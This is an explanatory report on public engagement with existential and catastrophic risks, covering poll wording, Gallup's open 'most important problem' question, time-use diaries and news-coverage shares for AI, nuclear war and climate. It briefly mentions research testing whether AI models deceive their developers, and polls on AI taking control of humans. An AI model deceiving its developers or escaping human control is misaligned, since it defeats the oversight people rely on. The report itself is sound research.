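# How much time the public gives to existential and global catastrophic risks

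## What counts as engagement with existential risk, and how can it be measured?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. Pollsters began asking the public about nuclear war soon after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, and they now also ask about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). They know much more about what people say they fear than about how often people think of these dangers, how much time they spend on them, or what they do about them.

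### The risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gives the standard definition of an existential risk, which is any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify, as would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if most people lived through it. Bostrom distinguished such outcomes from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a conventional world war. Humanity did recover from the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, a global catastrophe that killed over 3% of the world's population, according to *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction to the subject from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

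A test based on extinction alone would be simpler. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

Survey researchers often use a looser definition. The questionnaire in *Appendix B*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, described a "global risk" to respondents as one that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population, so a bad enough recession might count.

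Most people do not weigh these outcomes as Bostrom does. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, only 23% saw a bigger difference between 80% dead and everyone dead than between no catastrophe and 80% dead. A poll about "extinction" therefore probably also measures worry about lesser disasters, which is a practical reason to study the two kinds of risk together.

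The main dangers are advanced AI that people cannot control, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids also count. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. 80,000 Hours, which reproduces his table, concedes that people who choose to study these risks probably lean towards high estimates. The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the chance of extinction this century at around 1%.

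### Six levels of engagement

Engagement covers any attention or effort, from a passing thought to a full-time job. Splitting it into six levels helps because researchers measure each level with a different instrument and in different units.

| Level | What the person does | Usual instrument | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard of the danger | Recognises it when a pollster names it | Prompted poll | Share of respondents |
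| Stated concern | Reports worry when a pollster names it | Prompted poll | Share of respondents |
| Salience | Thinks of it without a prompt | Open-ended question | Share who mention it |
| Time spent | Reads, watches, talks or thinks about it | Time-use diary, audience data | Minutes |
| Action | Votes, marches, signs, donates, writes to a politician | Turnout or signature count | People or signatures |
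| Paid work | Holds a job that aims to reduce the danger | Staff count | Full-time equivalents |

**Having heard of the danger.** A prompted poll names a subject and asks how much the respondent has heard about it. The usual weakness is that the pollster names a broader subject than the danger itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 Americans how much they had heard, read or seen about artificial intelligence. Someone who has read fifty articles about chatbots, and none about losing control of AI, could truthfully answer "a great deal". Recognition also doesn't show when a person heard about a danger. Someone may have heard of nuclear winter once, at school.

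**Stated concern** is hard to measure because the word "concerned" is ambiguous. When YouGov asked Americans about AI ending the human race, 18% said they were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The research group Rethink Priorities noted that respondents could have meant that the outcome was likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it. In April 2023, the group asked more plainly how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all. The group found less worry even though its question covered a far wider range of harms than extinction.

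Wording can change prompted answers substantially. When Schubert and colleagues gave some of their British participants a short text asking them to consider the long-term consequences of each outcome, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50%. Lists of possible answers also present people with ideas they might never have had. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that included a zombie apocalypse. Three percent picked the zombie apocalypse, which gives some idea of how many answers to such a poll are jokes or careless clicks.

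**Salience** can be measured with open-ended questions, which don't give people a list of risks to choose from. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with roughly 17% who chose it when another pollster listed it as an option. AI's share was lower even though Elsey and Moss's respondents mostly gave three answers, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. The historian Alex Wellerstein described a similar pattern for nuclear war to the Associated Press reporters Fox and Fingerhut, saying that people often do not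 raise it themselves but will include it among their concerns when given the choice.

Even the open question mentions extinction, so the answers show what comes to mind once a researcher has asked someone to think about the end of humanity, but show little about how often people think about it unprompted. The question also has room for only three answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has put a very similar question to samples of about 300 Americans and counts as "aware" anyone who lists AI, robots or computers. Under that rule, someone who knows the case for AI risk well but ranks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics above it counts as unaware. The Observatory's figure therefore measures a mix of how readily AI comes to mind and how probable people think the risk is.

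A question can steer people's answers even if it doesn't mention extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were by far the most common answer, while 8% gave answers about robots and science fiction and 4% expressed a negative view. But asking for a *type* of AI encourages people to name a product. Experience sampling, in which researchers signal people at random moments and ask what is on their minds, would come closer to measuring how often people think about a risk in daily life. It is laborious, and measuring a rare thought would take an enormous number of signals.

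**Time spent** is probably the hardest of the six to observe. In a time-use diary, respondents list what they did over a day, with start and end times, and coders sort the entries into categories such as watching television or socialising. These categories generally leave out the subject, so a documentary on nuclear war is coded the same way as a cookery contest. Time spent worrying about a risk while washing up isn't recorded at all.

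Audience data from broadcasters and online platforms do identify the subject. The natural unit for video is the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person. However, viewer-minute counts also include videos playing to an empty room. A total of a million viewer-minutes could also come from either a million people who left after one minute or 10,000 people who stayed for 100 minutes.

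**Action.** Counts of marchers, signatures and donations are useful because they record what people did, rather than what they told a pollster. But these counts can give equal weight to very different amounts of effort, since signing an online petition takes seconds and a march can take a whole day. They can also overstate how many people took part, because one person may sign five petitions and organisers have a reason to overestimate crowds. Votes are even harder to interpret, since people choose a party for many reasons.

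**Paid work.** 80,000 Hours uses this level of engagement to judge how neglected a problem is, meaning how many people already work on it. The count depends on which jobs are included. A researcher who tests whether AI models deceive their developers clearly counts. A nurse in charge of infection control, or a diplomat for whom arms control is one of ten responsibilities, may or may not count, and such choices can change the total severalfold.

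### Why one level cannot stand in for another

A poll that asks how people feel about a risk doesn't measure how often they think about it. Someone can truthfully tell a pollster that she is "very concerned" about nuclear war and never think about the subject again.

The psychologist Susan Fiske documented this gap in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a review of more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. She examined beliefs, feelings and actions separately. People in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and in national polls about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. When researchers asked what emotions came to mind, the typical person reported fear and worry. Yet most people seldom thought about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it. They did not write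 to their representatives, join or fund relevant organisations, or sign petitions. Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it, who reports fear if asked but otherwise goes on with normal life.

These data are old and cover only one country and one danger, but they come from a period that Fiske describes as one of unprecedented worldwide concern over nuclear weapons, when people's feelings and actions could be expected to match. A researcher would have called the public frightened after looking only at the question about emotions, or indifferent after looking only at the membership rolls.

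Opinions about what society should do are also a poor measure of a person's own engagement. In the first experiment by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt that human extinction needs to be prevented. They also leaned towards funding that work ahead of areas such as education and health care. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found that people in the United States and China thought extinction prevention deserved greatly increased resources, though they saw it as one important issue among several. Agreeing that governments should spend more requires nothing more of a respondent, and neither result shows whether any participant had thought about the subject before the survey.

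The six levels also don't form a strict order. An engineer who maintains an asteroid-tracking telescope may spend a full working year on asteroid risk without worrying about it, and an anxious teenager who thinks about AI every night may never sign a petition.

### Adding up the time

Comparing the time the public spends on these risks with the time spent by people who work on them requires a common unit. A person-hour is one hour spent by one person, so ten people who each read for six minutes spend one person-hour in total. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time for a year, about 1,800 hours (40 hours a week for 45 weeks). Two people on half-time contracts make one FTE.

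If a million people each give a subject one minute, they spend 16,667 person-hours on it, or about nine FTE. Person-hours measure only the quantity of attention, so this total does not mean that a million separate minutes can produce what nine researchers could, and they will not produce a vaccine or a treaty.

Averages need more care, because engagement is so uneven. Take ten people and the minutes each gives to existential risk in one week:

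0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 20, 270

The total is 300 minutes, so the mean (the total divided by the number of people) is 30 minutes, though nobody in the group spends close to that. The median is the middle value when everyone is ranked by time spent, here halfway between the fifth and sixth people, and it is zero. One enthusiast accounts for 90% of the total. Without that person, the mean falls to about three minutes and the median stays at zero.

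Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The mean is the right figure for calculating a population's total hours, since multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. The median is the time spent by the person in the middle. The ranking shows how much time a person must spend to engage more than most people do. The person with 20 minutes, for example, is below the mean but ahead of eight of the other nine.

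How long a survey observes each person also matters. Suppose every adult spent exactly one hour a year on existential risk, all in one sitting, and a diary survey recorded the subject perfectly. If 10,000 people each filled in a diary for one random day, only about 27 would report any time on it. The mean would be correct, at around ten seconds a day, but the median would be zero, which could be misread to mean that almost nobody ever gives the subject any time.

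No known survey asks people directly how many minutes they spend on existential risk. The closest is a poll about the future in general by the Institute for the Future (2017), a California nonprofit, which asked more than 2,800 American adults how often they imagined things that might happen at various distances in time. More than half rarely or never thought 30 years ahead, and 21% did so less than once a year, as one of the institute's research directors reported in Slate's *Our Puny Human Brains Are Terrible at Thinking About the Future* (2017). The poll measured how often people thought about the future but not for how long, and it did not separate thoughts about existential risk from thoughts about personal matters such as retirement.

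Someone may have asked the question without publishing the answer. YouGov, for example, left 66 questions out of its August 2025 release. The Oregon Research Institute is running a larger academic project, funded by the US National Science Foundation until April 2028. Its project page, *The End of the World*, describes it as the first systematic study of public views on global catastrophic risks and human extinction. The plan covers risk perceptions, policy preferences and people's intentions to look for information, but does not mention how much time they already spend on the subject.

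## How worried do people say they are, and how often do they think about it?

Several American pollsters asked about AI and human survival in September 2026, after leading figures in the AI industry had publicly warned that the technology could end humanity. Most people said they were concerned. But when pollsters don't name a subject, hardly anyone brings up AI, climate change or disease. The little evidence on daily worry suggests that most people seldom think about such dangers.

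### Concern when the pollster names the danger

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), which found that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments using powerful AI, rather than AI that nobody controls.

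Two weeks earlier, on 13–15 September, the London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with a margin of error of about two points. This included 17% who said it was "almost certain" that it could, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

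CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), last updated on 18 September, likewise reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That worry covers harms much smaller than extinction, such as an AI system injuring a single patient.

Since 2023, YouGov has asked people how concerned they are about AI causing the end of humanity. Its article *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

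Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) allows a comparison with everyday economic worries. In its survey of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October, half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs, and far fewer (21%) about the stock market. Many more were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods (73%) and of gasoline and energy (74%). The question was about AI's economic role, so the answers probably reflect worry about jobs and electricity bills more than worry about survival.

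Nuclear war worries people about as much as AI does. YouGov surveyed 1,148 American citizens between 30 October and 2 November 2025, and 65% were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. Forty-six percent thought the United States was likely to get into one within ten years, and 52% thought the chance was greater than it had been a decade before. These questions were narrower than the Quinnipiac and Politico questions about human survival, which did not ask whether people expected to suffer personally and apparently set no deadline. But a nuclear war need not end humanity, so the 46% are not predicting extinction.

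*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. Its main study had 1,409 participants. People mean different things by the "end of the world", as Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026). Some mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia, and others the destruction of the planet by a comet or solar flare. That third of Americans would therefore include a believer who looks forward to a restored Earth as well as someone who expects everyone to die in a nuclear war.

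People have given much less worried answers when asked about extinction itself. Schubert and colleagues summarise two earlier surveys in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to go extinct at all, and most of those who did expect it thought it was at least 500 years away. Billet's third therefore doesn't mean that a third of the country expects human extinction.

### Are these settled opinions?

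People will usually answer a pollster's question even if they have never considered the subject. Survey researchers call answers made up on the spot pseudo-opinions, and Rethink Priorities named these as a hazard in its own polling on AI risk in 2023. One check is to ask about the same thing in different words, because pseudo-opinions should be more likely than settled ones to change with the wording.

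How likely people say extinction is depends heavily on the time limit in the question. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a date, 17% said very likely and 27% somewhat likely, or 44% in all. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults that April and set deadlines. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. Some drop is expected with a shorter deadline, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 50. The two pollsters also worded their answer options differently. Still, news reports could have given very different impressions of public opinion depending on which result they cited.

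Politico's 2026 question seems to have set no time limit. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that AI could destroy humanity "one day". The 63% would therefore include someone who expects this to happen in the year 2400 and has a fairly good reason not to spend time thinking about it now.

**The choice of answers** also affects the results. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters polled between 28 February and 2 March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned. That is a much more even split than Quinnipiac's 73% to 25%, but the Fox scale had no "somewhat concerned", the answer that 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose. People with mild concern had to choose between "very" and "not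 very", and many presumably chose "not very". The polls also differ in date, population and the danger they describe, so the scale probably explains only part of the gap.

Support for a pause in AI development depends on the alternatives in the same way:

- The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
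- Politico's poll set a pause against continued development and its possible benefits. The pause got 48%, and continued development 31%.
- Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

Most people in these polls want AI companies to go more slowly. Many of them seem to decide how much more slowly based on the answers the poll offers.

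The way a poll describes AI can also affect its results. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities used a different description and a longer list of answers, and estimated 48%. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. Rethink Priorities was not certain what caused the difference, but suggested that Monmouth's phrase may have made people imagine something hostile.

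**Party loyalty** may also affect how worried people say they are. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Over that period, the share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. The largest changes were an 18-point rise among liberal Democrats and a 14-point fall among conservative Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a similar reversal in the share of people who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that share fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

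The same thing may have happened to fears of losing control to AI. In the Fox poll in March, Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%) were among the groups most concerned about AI taking control. Six months later, in a Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

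Supporters of both parties have watched the same technology develop, so the opposite shifts in their views suggest that many people take their view from politicians they trust. President Trump, for example, has played down the danger. Another possible explanation is that Democrats have thought about the danger and trust a Republican government less to keep AI companies in check. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true of different people.

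Some answers look steadier. The share concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war was 69% in March 2022 and 65% in late 2025, which is close given the poll's four-point margin of error. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September 2026 in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, despite the warnings in between. A total can stay steady even when many people change their minds in opposite directions, as Pew's does. Pollsters would have to question the same people twice to find out how many give the same answer.

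Prompted polls could also understate concern if people are embarrassed to admit it. Rethink Priorities looked into this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the mean 18%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have been attributing their own private belief to others, or they may be bad at guessing such numbers. Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

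The polls are decent evidence that most Americans see AI and nuclear weapons as dangerous and want protection from them, but poor evidence of how strongly any one person feels. A difference of ten or twenty points between two AI polls may be due only to how the questions were worded.

### What people mention unprompted

Every month or so, Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* results for September 2026, the most common answer was the government and poor leadership (30%), followed by the cost of living (13%), the economy in general (11%) and immigration (10%). Only 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, 1% named the environment, pollution and climate change, and less than 0.5% named cancer, diseases and viruses. No more than 1% named technology in any month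 from March to September.

These figures are so low that it is tempting to conclude that nobody cares. But the question is a severe test, for several reasons.

The question is about problems facing this country today. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 could truthfully answer "inflation", since prices are the problem now and extinction would affect every country, not just America.

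Gallup also sorts the answers into broad classes. The technology class could include complaints about children's screen time, and a worry about AI taking jobs might go under unemployment. Gallup has no class for nuclear war, so an answer naming it might go under "Wars/War (nonspecific)/Fear of war" (2%), "Situation with Russia" (under 0.5%) or perhaps "War in the Middle East" (7%). The share of Americans who had an existential risk in mind could therefore be higher or lower than the few percent in the obvious classes.

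Most people also give only one answer, so when more people name one problem, fewer name others. The percentages in the September table add up to 133, or about four answers for every three people. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem. By mid-October, a month after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, only 20% did, although the economy had not improved.

Gallup's open question, which requires respondents to name a problem themselves, is a harder test than a list of problems. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which respondents said whether each item on a list was a very big problem for the country. Gallup asked its open question the same month.

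| Problem | Very big problem, from a list (Pew Research Center) | Named without a list (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Health care affordability | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | under 0.5% |
| Climate change | 39% | 1% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| International terrorism | 38% | under 0.5% |

The categories don't match exactly; Gallup's health care category, for instance, covers more than cost. Every issue gets a lower percentage when people are asked for the most important problem, because they can call any number of things very big problems but usually name only one as the most important. Drug addiction falls further than climate change, even though Americans are well aware of drugs. A score of 1% is therefore normal for a serious problem that isn't dominating politics.

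Still, some problems come to mind far more easily than others. Climate change and illegal immigration are almost level on Pew's list, but about eleven times as many people name immigration unprompted. The two subjects clearly get different amounts of public attention, which the list doesn't show.

AI scores low on the open question, and it also scores low when it is on a list of options. In July 2026, the news outlet Puck (2026) published a poll that asked voters to choose the country's top issue from 16 named options. AI was the first choice of 2% and the first or second choice of 4%. The environment and climate change got 2% and 6% on the same measures, while 45% put the cost of living first or second. Voters apparently rank AI low because they consider other issues more important, not because they forget about it.

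Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters about both extinction and their priorities between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Around two-thirds of the voters who listed AI did not think it was likely to cause extinction, and were presumably worried about something else, such as work.

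A voter who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and health care, still cares about it to some extent, so "don't care" is too strong. Jain's numbers are more troubling for the 27% who expect AI to end humanity. If more than nine in ten of them rank at least two other issues above AI, many probably either don't believe in that outcome the way they believe that food is expensive, or think it is too distant to matter now.

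Evidence from other countries is much thinner. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries a similar question and grouped their answers into 12 broad categories (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). The economy came first, with 23% of adults naming it in the typical country, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026). The categories are too broad to isolate any existential risk, but the results suggest that economic worries dominate well beyond the United States.

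### What comes to mind about extinction, and about AI

Researchers get fuller answers if they mention extinction but leave the causes open. Elsey and Moss estimated from a British survey in the summer of 2024 that 58% of British adults would name climate change among the three most likely causes of extinction, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids and other cosmic events. AI was well down the list at 9%. The ranking also depends on how answers are grouped. If answers about war in general are added to those about weapons of mass destruction, the combined figure is 75%, above climate change.

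YouGov got a similar order from a prompted list in 2023, with only the top two swapped. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (38%), pandemics (29%), asteroids (20%) and AI (17%). So the British seem to have a fairly stable idea of what might kill everyone, however researchers ask, though they may rarely think about it.

Elsey and Moss's survey is more than two years old, and AI has been in the news a great deal since. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans a similar question. The share naming AI among their top three causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey. Each survey had about 300 respondents, which gives the latest figure a margin of error of about five points either way. The rise is therefore almost certainly real among the kind of people who take these surveys.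 They are paid participants on the online platform Prolific, and may well spend more time reading about technology than the average American.

The Observatory calls this number "awareness". Its report describes the method as rough, says that some participants did not take every question seriously and gave contradictory answers, and concludes that the 24% is not very meaningful by itself. The author puts more trust in the upward trend, which seems right, since the flaws were probably similar in each survey.

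Readers also objected that the top-three rule misses people who know about the risk from AI but rank three others above it. The author doubted that this affected the results much, reasoning that few people have three other serious extinction worries. Elsey and Moss's data suggest otherwise, since about nine in ten of their respondents gave exactly three usable answers, and climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics were each listed by more than a third of the public. The rule could therefore be hiding a good deal of awareness of AI risk. If so, part of the rise to 24% would have come from people who already knew of the risk ranking it higher, rather than from people hearing of it for the first time.

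When people think about AI, danger is seldom the first thing that comes to mind. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February about what technology they first thought of, and chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Even if all the answers about robots and science fiction (8%) and all the negative views (4%) referred to danger, only about 12% would have thought of it first. The share who connect AI with danger at all is probably higher, since the question steers people towards products. In the same survey, 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Most of what people learned in those four years seems to be about what AI does for them.

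### How often people think about it

None of these measures shows how often people think about the risks. The most useful evidence on that is still Rethink Priorities' 2023 question about how much US adults worry in daily life about the negative effects of AI. In that survey, 72% worried little or not at all, an estimated 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

Even people who worried about AI may not have been worrying mainly about extinction. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall, and less strongly with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people may think about job loss more because they can do something about it.

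The 72% is hard to interpret because Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about anything else. Most Americans may also worry little from day to day about burglary or cancer. The survey dates from April 2023, when a third of Americans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. Almost half say so now, so daily worry may well have grown.

Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it in August 2026, though people can be worried about something without worrying about it daily. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Losing a job is about the most direct harm AI could do to a worker. If only about a quarter of workers worry about that, the share who regularly worry about extinction is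 probably smaller, although some people worry more about the world than about themselves.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is part of many people's daily lives, which could affect how often they think about its risks. In Pew's February survey, 36% of Americans said they interact with AI at least several times a day, so they are often reminded that the technology exists. It is unknown whether ordinary chatbot conversations ever lead people to think about human extinction, and for most people they probably don't.

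YouGov's 2025 survey asked Americans whether they had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack on their country, which comes close to asking whether they had ever thought the danger through. Only 37% said they had, and 52% said they had not, even though a single thought years ago would be enough for a yes. Yet 65% were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. So at least 28% of Americans, or more than two in five of those concerned, were concerned but did not say they had ever considered what they would do. Fiske's review found much the same combination of fear and inattention during the Cold War.

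Americans aged 45 and over were somewhat more likely than younger adults to have considered what they would do (42% against 31%), perhaps because many of them grew up during the Cold War, or because they have had more years to think about it.

In the Institute for the Future's 2017 poll, more than half of American adults said they rarely or never thought about what might happen 30 years ahead. Pollsters who ask about extinction within 50 or 100 years are therefore asking most respondents about a period they hardly ever think about, which is another reason to expect improvised answers. People who rarely think that far ahead also can't be thinking often about the more distant risks.

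As a very rough estimate, perhaps 2% to 10% of American adults often think of AI as a danger to humanity. The lower figure is the share of voters in Jain's poll who both thought extinction from AI likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. The upper figure is roughly the share who worried a lot in daily life about AI's harms of every kind in 2023. Either figure could be wrong, because someone can rank AI fifth as a political issue and still worry about it often, and the upper figure predates three years of news coverage of AI.

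## How many minutes do people spend on it?

American adults probably spend an average of about an hour and three-quarters a year on existential and global catastrophic risks. This middle estimate includes news, videos, books, films, conversation and private thought. The true figure could be as low as eight minutes or as high as fifteen hours, because the estimate relies on diaries and audience counts collected for other purposes, and on guesses where there are no data.

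### What the diaries record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is the best record of how Americans spend their days. During 2025, interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over and recorded how each had spent the previous day.

The table below shows the categories most likely to include time spent on existential risk. The times come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, and most of the examples come from its coding manual, the *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*.

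| Category | Minutes a day, averaged over everyone | Share who did it on a given day | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 157 | 74% | Any programme or film, including YouTube videos |
| Socialising and communicating | 35 | 30% | Face-to-face talk on any subject, parties |
| Relaxing and thinking | 21 | 20% | Worrying, daydreaming, sunbathing, sitting in a hot tub |
| Reading for personal interest | 16 | 16% | Novels, newspapers, magazines, audiobooks |
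| Computer use for leisure, except games | 13 | 15% | Browsing, Facebook, Twitter |
| Civic obligations and participation | About 0 | 0.1% | Voting, jury duty, meeting a member of Congress or a parole officer |

These times are upper limits, because none of the activity codes identifies a subject. The 21 minutes of relaxing and thinking include all worrying that people reported as their main activity, whether about nuclear war or the rent, and a good deal of time spent sunbathing. The first five categories add up to about four hours a day, which is too high a limit to narrow the estimate much.

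Only the civic category gives an upper limit low enough to be useful. The Bureau lists its average as "approximately zero", which means it rounds to 0.00 hours, or less than about 18 seconds a day and under two hours a year. Some of that time goes to jury duty and court appearances, so the average American can't be spending much time lobbying politicians in person about existential risk, or about anything else. The 2025 figure misses the main election day because a government shutdown stopped the interviews, leaving no diaries for 30 September to 11 November.

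Older people have the most time to read and think about these risks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), people aged 65 and over spent about 34 minutes a day relaxing and thinking, compared with 15 minutes among those aged 25 to 34. They also read for about three times as long.

The ceilings cover only main activities, so they could miss a lot of time. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, writes that people spend four to five hours a day on their smartphones, while the American diaries record 13 minutes of leisure computer use. Part of the difference is that games, calls and videos are coded separately, but people also look at their phones while eating, working and watching television.

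### Time with the news

Most people probably come across these risks mainly through the news. The diaries have no code for news, so watching the evening bulletin, listening to the radio, reading a newspaper and scrolling through headlines fall under four different codes. The estimates below therefore use an assumed 30 minutes a day, or about 183 hours a year, for people who follow the news, with 10 and 60 minutes a day as alternatives.

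Among catastrophic risks, climate change has the best data on its share of that news. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reports a search of 248 US online outlets, in which the phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4% of news items in 2021, 1.3% in 2025 and 1.1% in the first three months of 2026. A person who spends 30 minutes a day on news, and 1.3% of that time on climate change, would spend about 2.4 hours a year on the subject. This overstates the time given to climate change as a catastrophic risk, because many of those items mention it once, in a story about something else, and others are about local flooding or car sales.

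Television figures measure minutes on air. The watchdog group Media Matters found that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast 505 minutes of climate coverage in 2025, down from 771 in 2024. A viewer who watched all 201 segments would have spent about eight and a half hours on them. Someone who watched every programme on just one network would have seen perhaps a third of that.

French viewers may get more. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, reports that environmental issues took up 4.9% of airtime on French news programmes in 2025, or about nine hours a year for someone who watches 30 minutes a day. But the French category covers the environment in general, so it can include practical heatwave advice that isn't about the collapse of civilisation. Two summer heatwaves helped push the figure up from 3.7% the year before.

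*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that reported harms and to sort those harms into categories. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one harm, 7.24% raised an existential risk, such as human extinction or a loss of control over AI that leads to war. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the articles collected. Articles about harm to society, including job losses and political deception, were seven times as common.

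The 2.8% is approximate. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, though existential risk was one of the six it detected well enough for the researchers to keep. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from reading about three-quarters of the articles they had identified, so newspapers that charge readers may be badly underrepresented. The method counts a passing quotation about extinction the same as a long feature on it.

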